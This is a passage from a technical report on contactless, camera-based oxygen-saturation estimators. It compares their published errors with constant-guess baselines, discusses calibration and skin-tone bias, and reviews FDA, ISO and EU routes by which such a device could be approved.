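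where α and β are the values that best fit the finger clip's readings from the first part of that person's own recording. If α comes out zero or negative, the system instead displays the average of the clip's readings. In those cases the "estimate" is a flat line copied from the reference device.

| Recordings | Person's own clip readings used for calibration | Network's error | Baseline's error |
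|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua | First half (270) | 1.69 | 1.71 |
| Tsinghua | First 5 | 2.33 | 2.27 |
| Tokyo, forehead | First half (270) | 3.24 | 5.62 |
| Tokyo, forehead | First 135 | 6.10 | 7.36 |
| Tokyo, forehead | First 5 | 5.85 | 7.27 |
| Tokyo, forehead | None | 4.93 | 5.75 |
| Tokyo, whole face | First half (270) | 4.47 | 5.52 |

On the Tsinghua recordings, the network's error was 0.02 points lower than the guess's, well within the margin of about 0.1 that Tang's team give for either figure. With only five calibration readings, the network did slightly worse than the guess. The error of 1.69 is the smallest in the study, but it is no evidence that the network measured anything.

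The Tokyo forehead recordings are much better evidence. The network's error was 3.24, far below the baseline's 5.62, and its output had a correlation of 0.78 with the clip's. But the error is within the old limit of 4 only when the network is calibrated with four and a half minutes of the same person's clip readings. Without them it is 4.93. That figure may be too low, because Tang's team list exactly the same results for a version with α fixed at 0.5, which according to their table used 270 readings. The supposedly uncalibrated network may therefore have used some clip readings too.

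### What calibration to each person involves

A camera may need this kind of help because the relation between colour ratio and SpO2 differs from person to person. In *Align the GAP*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) filmed three people under constant light, at rest and during a 30-second breath-hold, and fitted a line from the ratio to SpO2 for each of them. The lines had clearly different intercepts, so the same ratio corresponded to different saturations in different people. Three people is a very small sample, but finger clips show the same effect to a smaller degree. It leaves each person with a fixed error that averaging more readings cannot remove.

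In Tang's results, which readings were used for calibration mattered more than how many. Calibrating on the first 5 or the first 135 readings made the Tokyo errors larger than no calibration did. The correlation stayed between 0.76 and 0.78 throughout, because calibration only rescales and shifts the output, which does not change how well it follows the reference. In the first two minutes the volunteers' saturation had probably barely started to fall, and a slope fitted to nearly flat data is mostly noise. With five readings chosen at different saturations, the error was 4.48 instead of 5.85.

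To calibrate the camera well, someone has to record the person's saturation with a clip-on oximeter while it is low. A hospital might be able to do this for a patient whose saturation already dips, then remove the clip and continue monitoring with the camera. Calibrating the camera for a healthy new user at home would require deliberately lowering their saturation. Tang's team left the chosen-readings method out of their main results because the time needed to collect the readings is unpredictable, and they list the dependence on calibration as a limitation.

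The test may also be unfair. The paper calculates the errors from the calibrated output and does not state that the readings used for calibration were left out. If they were included, half of the 3.24 comes from data used to fit α and β. In a controlled desaturation study, calibrating on the test volunteers would in any case break the rule that calibration and test volunteers must be separate.

Wang's team want to adapt a network to its user from unlabelled video instead, with no clip. This would avoid the problem of the reference readings, and a laboratory could presumably test such a device on volunteers as it is. But part of their training method alters the balance between the pulses in different colours to imitate changes of lighting, while treating the person's condition as unchanged. A network that learns to ignore that balance might be steadier under new lighting but worse at measuring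 saturation, because the balance carries the saturation signal. They say that clinic-level accuracy for contactless SpO2 "remains challenging".

### A phone camera under the finger

The study with the widest range of saturations used a camera that touched the skin. Hoffman, Viswanath and colleagues (2022), in *Smartphone camera oximetry in an induced hypoxemia study*, lowered the oxygen saturation of six people in steps to 70 percent over 13 to 19 minutes. Each person held one finger over a phone's camera and flash and wore a finger clip on another. This is the fingertip study whose developers proposed using their method for screening. The network takes three seconds of red, green and blue brightness as input, and the team tested it on each person after training and tuning it on the other five.

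The six people's separate Arms values averaged 5.55 (standard deviation 1.89), well above the 3.5 that the FDA recommends for reflectance sensors. ISO's Arms pools all the pairs, which would raise the figure to about 5.8 because squaring gives more weight to the people for whom the device did worst. Many papers on learned estimators also average their errors over people or videos, so the published figures tend to be a little lower than a pooled Arms from the same data.

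For three of the six people, the network consistently read too high when saturation was below 80 percent. This is the most dangerous kind of error, and is typical of a network that was trained on few extreme values and pulls its estimates towards the middle. For one volunteer with thickened skin on the fingers, the mean absolute error was 8.56.

Hoffman and colleagues also repeated the training and testing without any readings below 85 percent. The mean absolute error fell from 5.00 to 3.06, close to that of earlier phone studies, none of which had much data below 85. But the narrower range made the task easier, so the smaller error is weaker evidence that the network can estimate oxygen saturation. If the readings were spread evenly, a constant guess would have a mean absolute error of 7.5 over the full range and 3.75 above 85. The network's error was a third lower than the guess's over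 the full range, but less than a fifth lower above 85.

The network's output was a little more useful for screening. With the alarm set at a displayed value of 88, it caught 81 percent of the readings below 90 and wrongly flagged 21 percent of the rest. Moving the alarm to 90 caught 92 percent of the low readings but raised the share of false alarms among the rest to 35 percent. Hoffman's team consider the model insufficient for medical use in its present form.

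Comparing the estimators' errors with the error of a constant guess changes their ranking. The last column of the table shows the share of the constant guess's squared error that each estimator removes, calculated as one minus the squared ratio of the estimator's error to the guess's error.

| Study | Estimator's error | Error of a guess | Squared error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramírez and colleagues, wristband, at rest | 2.61 | 1.35 | None |
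| Tang and colleagues, Tsinghua, calibrated | 1.69 | 1.71 | 2 percent |
| Tang and colleagues, Tokyo forehead, uncalibrated | 4.93 | 5.75 | 26 percent |
| Dewagiri and colleagues, their own newborns | 2.18 | About 2.8 | 39 percent |
| Hoffman and colleagues, finger on the phone | 5.55 | Up to 8.7 | Up to 59 percent |
| Tang and colleagues, Tokyo forehead, calibrated | 3.24 | 5.62 | 67 percent |

The guesses are not all calculated the same way. For Tang's study the column gives the baseline. For Hoffman's it assumes readings spread evenly from 70 to 100 percent, which somewhat overstates the guess's error because the actual readings averaged 87. Still, the phone camera is among the better supported as a measuring device despite having the largest error in the table, while the Tsinghua result has the smallest error and almost no support. Comparing only the published errors with the limit of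 4 would reverse that ranking.

### New people and new cameras

A network with many constants can memorise its training recordings. The hand-video researchers tested three versions of their network on a small public set of videos of fingers pressed against a phone, with 14 recordings for training and seven for testing. The largest version had an error of 0.99 on the training recordings and 3.69 on the test recordings, compared with 0.59 and 1.64 for the smallest. Most recent studies guard against this by testing on people who do not appear in the training recordings, and all the camera results in the last table come from such tests.

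A new camera is a harder test, and few studies include one. Tang's team trained their network on two of their three sets of recordings and tested it on the third. On the Tokyo forehead recordings, with calibration on the first half, the error rose only from 3.24 to 4.11. But the training data included the Tokyo whole-face recordings, made with the same camera model and type of lamp, so this was not a test on new equipment.

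The test on the Tsinghua recordings is cleaner because the network was trained only in Tokyo, with a different camera and lighting. Its error was 1.74, slightly worse than the baseline's 1.71. Tang's team say the method failed to generalise there, and suggest the difference in equipment and surroundings as one reason. The narrow spread of saturation at Tsinghua is probably another, since a network can't improve much on a guess when saturation varies so little. Neither result shows that a learned estimator would work on a phone it wasn't trained on.

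When Dewagiri's team moved their newborn heart-rate network from NBHR to their own ward without retraining, its mean absolute error rose from 2.97 to 5.34 beats a minute. This is indirect evidence about saturation, for which they report results only after retraining on infants from the same ward. Such retraining resembles how a clip maker fits a new calibration curve for new hardware, and the team kept the infants used for retraining separate from those used for testing. A hospital with another camera might therefore need to retrain the network with its own reference readings.

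### Skin tone

Some results suggest that learned estimators work better on dark skin. In the Tsinghua recordings, on a skin-tone scale of 1 to 6, the root mean square error was 1.39 for the two darkest tones, 1.92 for the middle two and 1.49 for the two lightest. In the hand-video study, when the estimators were tested on new people using video of the back of the hand, estimates followed saturation more closely in the darker group than in the lighter one.

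Neither finding is strong evidence. The darkest Tsinghua group consists of 23 videos, perhaps 15 people, and the darker group in the hand-video study had four people. Under the FDA's draft, a study of 150 people would need at least 38 in the darkest group. If the network does no better than a guess on the Tsinghua recordings, the error for each group also mainly reflects how much that group's saturation varied, so people whose saturation changed less would appear to be measured better, whatever their skin tone.

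The regulators also limit bias, but neither study compares it. The Tsinghua table gives the size of the errors but not their direction, and the hand-video comparison uses correlations. A device could read 3 points too high for every dark-skinned person and still correlate perfectly with the clip. Dewagiri's team chose their ward partly because its infants have a different skin tone from those in NBHR, but they do not break the saturation errors down by skin tone.

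If the reference finger clip reads 1.5 points too high on dark skin, the training data will contain that error. Skin colour is one of the easiest features for a network to detect in video, so the network would learn to add 1.5 points for dark-skinned people. Testing it against the same model of clip would then show no difference in error between skin-colour groups. The Contec CMS50E, an inexpensive clip, supplied the reference readings at Tsinghua, in the hand-video study and in PURE.

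### No test against arterial blood

By late 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a learned contactless estimator against arterial blood at saturations down to 70 percent. Several studies come close. Van Gastel and Verkruysse calibrated a camera from 70 to 100 percent in a hypoxia laboratory, but used a formula rather than a network. Hoffman's study used a network, and its volunteers reached 70 percent, but they held a finger against the lens and the reference was a clip-on oximeter. Lee and colleagues tested a chest patch with the full arterial protocol in 2026, but the patch sticks to the skin and uses a fitted curve. Tang's study tested a learned contactless estimator during real oxygen shortage, but replaced clip readings below 80 percent with 80, so an estimator that displayed 80 for someone at 73 would have been scored as correct.

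This leaves out saturations from 70 to 80 percent, where the FDA's draft wants at least 30 percent of the pairs and where Hoffman's network failed most seriously. Tang's team also smoothed the clip's readings so heavily that changes lasting less than about 40 seconds largely disappear, which makes the reference easier to track than a patient's real saturation.

The total error also includes the clip's own error. If that is 2 points against blood and independent of the camera's, the Tokyo error rises from 3.24 to about 3.8, and the newborn error from 2.18 to almost 3.0. The Tokyo result would still narrowly pass the old limit, but only with per-person calibration. The newborn result would be about at the new limit, for infants whose saturation never fell below 87.

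Practical obstacles do not explain the gap very well. The Tokyo volunteers breathed through a mask while a camera filmed their foreheads, so a laboratory that already takes arterial samples could add a camera to its usual protocol. Training is the expensive part, because a network needs many more people than the five Lee's team used to fit a curve with three constants, and nobody used for training can take part in the test. It would be far cheaper to train on clip readings and save the arterial samples for the test. The network would then learn the clip's errors, but the test would at least reveal them.

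## How a contactless device could be approved for medical use

ISO publishes the standard for pulse oximeters but does not test, certify or approve them. Following the standard is voluntary unless a regulator or buyer requires it, and meeting the accuracy limit does not entitle a company to sell a device for medical use. Regulators decide on approval, and they may accept conformity with the standard as part of the evidence. Cheng and So's team blurred the distinction between meeting the standard and being approved when they compared their network's error with the standard for "an approved pulse oximeter".

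A manufacturer can hire a laboratory to check a device against the standard clause by clause, but a buyer needs to read more than the summary of the result. For Centre Testing International's *Test Report ISO 80601-2-61* (2020), a laboratory in Shenzhen examined a finger oximeter made by Beijing Choice Electronic and concluded that it complied in all applicable tests. The clauses it had not evaluated included those on collecting the accuracy data, analysing them and choosing the volunteers. It still marked the 4 percent limit as passed, noting that the user manual disclosed the accuracy. The manufacturer may well have had a desaturation study from elsewhere, but a hospital could not tell from the summary alone.

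### Clearance, De Novo and the CE mark

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Any type of device that was not on the market before 28 May 1976 starts in class III, the highest-risk class, whatever its actual risk, and needs premarket approval, the most demanding review. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Software for Optical Camera-Based Measurement* (2023), an order published in the Federal Register, describes the two usual ways to avoid this requirement.

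The first route is a 510(k) notification, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the device. The agency expects most oximeter submissions to take this route.

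In July 2026, the FDA cleared a wearable patch from LifeLens Technologies that records the heart's electrical activity, SpO2 and several other measurements. The company named two predicates, its own earlier heart monitor and another firm's patch that already measured SpO2. It supported the SpO2 function with arterial samples from 29 people, at saturations from 70 to 100 percent, and specifies an accuracy of 3.2 percent. Neither the sample size nor the accuracy would meet the FDA's 2025 draft guidance, which asks for at least 150 people and an Arms below 3 percent. The accuracy is within the 3.5 percent that the 2013 guidance allows for sensors that measure reflected light, so the agency evidently still uses the older document.

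The second way is a De Novo request, for a new type of device with no suitable predicate. If the FDA finds that it can control the risks without premarket approval, it puts the device in class I or II. For class II it also writes special controls, which are requirements specific to that type of device. Later manufacturers can use the device as the predicate in a 510(k). The FDA has 120 days by law to decide, but Oxehealth, a British company whose camera software measures pulse and breathing, waited from 27 March 2020 to 26 March 2021.

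In the European Union, the manufacturer puts the CE mark on a device to declare that it meets the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). For most devices in class I, the lowest class, nobody outside the company reviews the evidence first. From class IIa upwards, a notified body, usually a private company appointed by a national authority, must assess the manufacturer. Software that monitors the body is normally in class IIa, but it is in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put a patient in immediate danger, which would include oxygen saturation in an emergency department. A buyer can therefore learn little about a camera's accuracy from its CE mark without also knowing its class and the purpose the manufacturer declared.

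Standards committees wrote the 2026 edition of the oximeter standard with the MDR's safety and performance requirements in mind, so European manufacturers can also use conformity with the standard as evidence that their devices meet those requirements.

### Whether the standard's wording fits a camera

To conform to the ISO standard, a camera would have to meet other requirements besides the accuracy limit. The third edition of the standard covers "pulse oximeter equipment", including any part necessary for normal use, such as the monitor, probe or cable extender. It excludes oximeters for laboratory research, those intended solely for fetuses and those that need a blood sample, but does not list cameras among the exclusions.

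The exclusion for "remote" equipment covers remote or secondary equipment that displays SpO2 values outside the patient's surroundings, such as a screen at a nurses' station that repeats the number from a bedside monitor. It does not cover equipment that measures SpO2 from a distance.

Clauses written for a probe on the skin are harder to apply to a contactless device. The Shenzhen laboratory's report lists many of them from the 2017 edition. For example, the probe must not heat the skin above 41 °C without special precautions, and the manual must give the longest time a probe may stay in one place. The 2026 edition still has a section on probes and an annex on skin temperature. But a laboratory can mark a clause as not applicable, as Centre Testing International did with the alarm requirements because the clip had no alarm. A laboratory could presumably do the same with the contact clauses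 for a device that never touches the patient.

Three other requirements in the 2017 edition would be harder for a phone app to satisfy:

- The instructions must give the peak wavelengths and maximum power of the light that the probe emits. A camera system with its own lamps can state these. An app that relies on room light cannot.
- The casing must keep out dripping water. An app developer has no control over the casing of the user's phone.
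- Every combination of parts that the manufacturer specifies must comply. An app that supports 50 phone models has 50 combinations, and the 2026 edition makes clear that the clinical accuracy check has to include accessories.

The oximeter standard also belongs to a series on medical electrical equipment, whereas an app is software that runs on another company's hardware. IEC 82304-1 is a general standard for health software sold without its own hardware, but it does not set an accuracy limit for SpO2. A hospital camera with its own lamps could plausibly conform to the oximeter standard, but an app meant to work on any phone in any light probably could not, even with a very low Arms.

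### Whether a camera counts as an oximeter in the United States

US regulations define an oximeter as a device that transmits radiation "at a known wavelength(s) through blood" and measures saturation from the light that blood reflects or scatters. A camera system with lamps at 660 and 840 nanometres fits this definition reasonably well. A webcam in a living room fits poorly, because it transmits no light and the wavelengths reaching the skin depend on the bulb and the time of day. Unknown lighting is also a major source of measurement error, so the cameras that fall outside the definition are almost the same ones that are prone to this error.

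The FDA's 2025 draft guidance likewise assumes contact. It describes an oximeter as typically consisting of a sensor applied over intact skin, an extender cable and a monitor, and its sample comparison table includes the sensor's location on the body. For part of the skin-tone analysis, the manufacturer measures the individual typology angle (ITA) at the point where the sensor's light enters the skin. Room light enters the skin everywhere, so the obvious substitute is to measure the patch of skin that the software analyses. This works if the patch is always on the forehead. If the software sometimes uses the cheeks instead, the manufacturer would have to measure both places and test them separately.

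Machine learning is a much smaller obstacle to approval. In the draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe how the device turns optical signals into SpO2, including any "machine learning/artificial intelligence routines" and any correction for melanin. The agency evidently expects some oximeters to use learned estimators and does not treat those oximeters as a different kind of device.

A learned estimator could still fall outside the category because of what it measures. The draft covers devices that estimate both arterial saturation and pulse rate, and it excludes tissue oximeters, which measure oxygen in the mixed blood of a tissue. The single-frame network by Tang's team can't measure pulse rate from one image, and its developers would have to show that it tracks arterial rather than tissue saturation.

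A 510(k) is difficult for a contactless oximeter because neither a finger clip nor a camera that the FDA cleared for pulse rate matches both its intended use and its technology. The clip has the same intended use, but a contactless device raises questions that a clip does not, about room lighting, distance and the possibility of measuring the wrong face. The camera has similar technology but a different intended use. The company cannot take the intended use from the clip and the technology from the camera, because the FDA does not accept such "split predicates". LifeLens could use two predicates because both were wearables with the same kinds of sensor as its own device.

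De Novo is therefore the more likely route, at least for the first company. It has already produced one new class of SpO2 device, over-the-counter monitors that measure pulse rate and oxygen saturation in infants. That class's definition requires only that the device use photoplethysmography and does not mention known wavelengths, which shows that the FDA can word a definition more broadly.

### Approved camera products

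FDA created a device class for software that estimates pulse, heart, breathing or respiratory rate from video when it granted Oxehealth's De Novo request. Neither that class, 21 CFR 870.2785, nor the related class for systems that combine hardware and software, described in Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2786*, includes oxygen saturation. By July 2026, FDA's *TPLC* database listed seven companies in the software class, with 12 clearances in addition to Oxehealth's original authorisation.

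The special controls for this class indicate what the agency might require of a contactless oximeter. If the camera is not part of the product, the company must fully specify the hardware and test that it supplies adequate data. The clinical data must represent the people who will use the device and the expected range of data quality. The company must also compare the output with that of a clinically accurate device that touches the patient. It must state on the label that the measurements only supplement other information, and the class excludes devices that direct treatment on their own.

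That last restriction would take away much of the value of an SpO2 reading, because nurses use it to start and adjust oxygen. The FDA has also cleared these products mostly for healthy people. Its May 2026 clearance of PanopticAI's phone app covers adults aged 18 to 60 who do not need critical care or continuous monitoring, according to Innolitics' *PanopticAI Vital Signs (1.6.1-22)*. An earlier clearance restricted the app to healthy subjects. Innolitics also records that the app uses ambient light, so the FDA does not object in principle to measuring a pulse under uncontrolled lighting.

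| Product | Approval | Measurements the approval covers |
|---|---|---|
| Oxehealth Vital Signs | FDA De Novo, 2021 | Pulse and breathing rates |
| FaceHeart Vitals | FDA clearance, 2023 | Heart rate |
| PanopticAI Vital Signs | FDA clearance, 2026 | Pulse and respiratory rates |
| Presage SmartSpectra | FDA clearance, 2026 | Pulse and breathing rates |
| Lifelight | CE mark, class IIa | Blood pressure and pulse |

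As of December 2026, no contactless device appears to have obtained an FDA clearance or a CE mark that names SpO2, but a reader of the advertising could easily conclude that the FDA had checked some devices' SpO2 readings. FDA (2023) cleared FaceHeart's software in the class for rates. The company's announcement, carried by Notebookcheck, describes the clearance as one for heart rate, but also says that the product lets anyone measure blood pressure and oxygen saturation. PanopticAI describes its technology as FDA-cleared and lists oxygen saturation among the things it "accurately measures", according to TechNode Global's *FDA Clears PanopticAI's Contactless Respiratory Rate Measurement*. MedTech Spectrum's *Presage gains FDA clearance for contactless vital signs monitoring* is clearer, since it names only the two rates as cleared.

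European announcements need similar care. In 2018, Postelnicu reported in *Oxford University spin-off receives 'world-first' accreditation for vital signs measurement software* that Oxehealth's software had become a class IIa device, and likened it to a pulse oximeter. The two use a similar optical method, but the FDA's later classification of the product covers only rates, not oxygen saturation. Lifelight is a British app that films the face. In 2020, its developer was working on a home version that would include oxygen saturation, according to *Lifelight First for monitoring vital signs*, a briefing from NICE, which advises the National Health Service on new treatments and technologies. Lifelight now advertises its class IIa app as certified for blood pressure and pulse.

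An Italian app called comestai check has a CE mark as a class I medical device. The announcement, *come stai Solutions Powered by Binah.ai Set New Standard for Digital Health* (2026), calls this a certification, but the reference number it gives appears to be a registration with the Italian health ministry. The announcement promises "multiple vital and risk parameters" from a phone camera, without naming SpO2. Manufacturers of class I devices normally declare conformity themselves, so the mark would be weak evidence of accuracy even if SpO2 were included. Although the app is marked as a medical device, Binah.ai, which supplies its underlying software, states that its own product is for general wellness only.

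### The wellness route

A company can avoid review in the United States by selling an oximeter for sport, aviation or general wellness. The FDA told its advisory panel in 2024 that such products are often sold directly to consumers and may use phone apps to estimate oxygen saturation for non-medical purposes. Whether a device needs review depends on the purpose the company declares, so a device may need review even if another with identical hardware and software does not.

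A single product can also combine functions the FDA has reviewed with functions it has not. When the FDA cleared the LifeLens patch, it reviewed the SpO2 and heart measurements but assessed the step counts only for whether they might interfere with the reviewed functions. A phone app could likewise show a cleared pulse rate and an unreviewed SpO2 figure on one screen, in the same typeface, distinguished only in the fine print.

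The wellness route is reasonable for a feature that shows hikers how altitude affects them. It is a poor fit for people with lung disease, who may act on the reading regardless of the label. A company that advertised the reading for detecting illness would lose the exemption, because the product would then have a medical purpose. For a product that screens for a particular disease, the FDA asks in its draft for clinical data on that use as well as the general accuracy study.

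### Changing a learned model after approval

A clip's calibration curve can stay the same for years, but developers of a learned estimator will want to retrain it when they have more recordings or when a new phone comes out, and retraining can change all of its constants. In its 2013 guidance, the FDA recommends new accuracy tests on people whenever a manufacturer modifies a cleared oximeter's SpO2 algorithm or significantly modifies its optical sensor. Retraining the network is an algorithm change, and supporting a new phone would probably be a sensor change.

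When a manufacturer changes the model, it must also decide whether the change needs a new 510(k), and the FDA has published guidance on making that decision for software. Even if it doesn't, the company must review, approve and document the change. Many developers avoid these steps by freezing the model. Lifelight, for example, used a fixed algorithm when NICE assessed it.

Since the end of 2022, US law has offered an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. In its original submission, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what results would make it abandon the change. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A plan for a camera oximeter might allow retraining on more people and the addition of named phone models, but not a move from adults to newborns. Oxehealth's latest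 clearance did not include such a plan, according to 510k Database, an independent site that republishes FDA records. The FDA took 290 days to reach that decision, in February 2026. At that speed, a company without a plan could release roughly one retrained model a year.

Cameras have an advantage here that clips lack. If the laboratory keeps the raw video from a desaturation study along with the arterial values, the developers can run a new model on the old recordings without drawing any more blood. This works only for the cameras and lamps in the recordings, and it becomes less trustworthy each time they do it. Suppose a team retrains its network ten times, every version has a true Arms of 3.2, and chance makes the measured values scatter around that with a standard deviation of 0.2. The best of ten such values lies on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean:

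$$3.2 - 1.54 \times 0.2 \approx 2.9$$

The team would release a version that appears to meet a limit of 3, although none of the ten versions does. A sensible plan would cap the number of attempts and set aside some volunteers' recordings to test each release.

Reports from users are unlikely to catch an update that makes readings less accurate. The FDA searched its records for 2000 to October 2023 and found 12,248 adverse event reports on medical oximeters. Its staff examined the 681 that mentioned skin or concerned a death, and judged 101 to be potentially related to inaccurate readings. Of those 101, 85 had too little information to tell why the reading was wrong. A nurse usually has no arterial sample to compare with the display, so an error of 3 percentage points goes unnoticed. The manufacturer would have to check accuracy deliberately, for example by comparing the camera's readings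 with blood tests at a few hospitals after each update.

The FDA has not finished its general guidance on devices that use artificial intelligence or its guidance on oximeters, so a company planning a learned contactless oximeter now has to work from two drafts. The FDA published both in January 2025, and the AI draft covers submissions for AI devices and later changes to them. Taylor reported that finalising the AI guidance is a top priority for fiscal year 2027, whereas the oximeter guidance is in the second tier.

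In Europe, the AI Act would add duties for high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body must assess that device. A learned estimator in class IIa or IIb would meet both conditions, while one in class I generally would not. The provider of a high-risk system must manage the quality of its training data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and robust. A clip with a fitted curve of two or three constants would probably not count as an AI system, although it is mathematically similar to a learned estimator.

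These duties do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the high-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices to August 2028. The European Commission has also proposed changing how the Act applies to medical devices, so the duties could change before then. Under the Act's version of a change plan, a change does not require a new assessment if the provider specified it in advance and the notified body assessed it at the start.

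### What a full submission would contain

To be approved, a contactless oximeter must meet nearly all the expectations for a clip-on oximeter, and some additional ones for the camera, the room and the training data. The table combines the FDA's recommendations for oximeters with its requirements for camera software that measures pulse or breathing rate. The right-hand column is an estimate of what the FDA would ask for, because no company appears to have taken a contactless SpO2 device through the process.

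| Part of the submission | Finger clip | Contactless learned estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Optics | Wavelengths of the diodes, type of sensor | Colour response of each supported camera, and the lamps it may work under |
| Algorithm | Signal processing and calibration | Training recordings, the reference they used, and the exact version tested |
| Accuracy | Arterial samples between 70 and 100 percent | The same, with bare skin in view, at the intended distances and under the intended lamps |
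| Skin tone | ITA under the sensor, Monk group | ITA of the skin that the software analyses, Monk group |
| Contact safety | Skin temperature, materials | Little, apart from eye safety if the device has its own lamps |
| Mistakes in use | Cold finger, badly placed clip | Covered face, movement, dim light, a second person in the picture |

Software and cybersecurity documents, labels and a usability study apply to both.

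The accuracy study would cost the most, but testing several models together would be cheaper with cameras than with finger clips. Several phones can film the same forehead at once, whereas a volunteer has only ten fingers for clips. Lamps would have to be tested one at a time. If the laboratory switched between two lamps halfway through a session, each volunteer would give about 12 pairs under each, so reaching the draft's 3,000 pairs per lamp would take 250 volunteers instead of 150.

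If a company pooled the pairs from all the lamps instead, the Arms could hide a bias under one lamp, just as it can hide a bias in one group of people. A camera with a spread of 2 points could read 4 points too high under warm bulbs and still meet a limit of 3, if only a fifth of the pairs came from such bulbs. The FDA could prevent this by requiring a separate result for each lamp, or the company could avoid the problem by supplying its own lamp. Supplying a lamp is probably cheaper, and it would also bring the device closer to the legal definition of an oximeter.

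### One standard or two

Anyone who wants the same accuracy limit for every method has good reason to keep the existing standard. If contactless devices had their own standard, its committee would face pressure to set a limit that existing products could meet. Companies could then advertise conformity with an international standard for SpO2, and few buyers would notice that it was a different, weaker one. The most valuable part of the existing standard, the desaturation study with arterial blood, also does not depend on where the sensor is.

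One argument for a separate standard is that the present one was written for probes and has no tests for lighting, distance, face detection or unfamiliar phones. If a laboratory skipped the clauses that don't apply to cameras, a camera could conform without being tested for its most likely failures. Separate standards are also normal in this field. The same series has one for clinical thermometers and another for thermal cameras that screen people for fever, and cerebral tissue oximeters have their own. A separate standard could also include criteria for screening.

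A standard for contactless devices could adopt the accuracy limit, arterial blood study and skin-tone comparison from ISO 80601-2-61 by reference, and add tests for lighting and distance. Devices that only screen or follow trends could have a different criterion if they do not display an oxygen saturation percentage.

The next edition of the existing standard could take a long time, since the first three appeared in 2011, 2017 and 2026. A De Novo decision could come sooner, and the special controls the FDA wrote for the first successful device would then bind every later company that used that device as a predicate. For the class that covers pulse and breathing rates, the FDA requires comparison with a device that touches the patient. If it copied that wording for SpO2, a company could use a finger clip as the reference, and the camera would also have the clip's errors on dark skin without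 anyone measuring them. The SpO2 controls would therefore need to require comparison with arterial blood.
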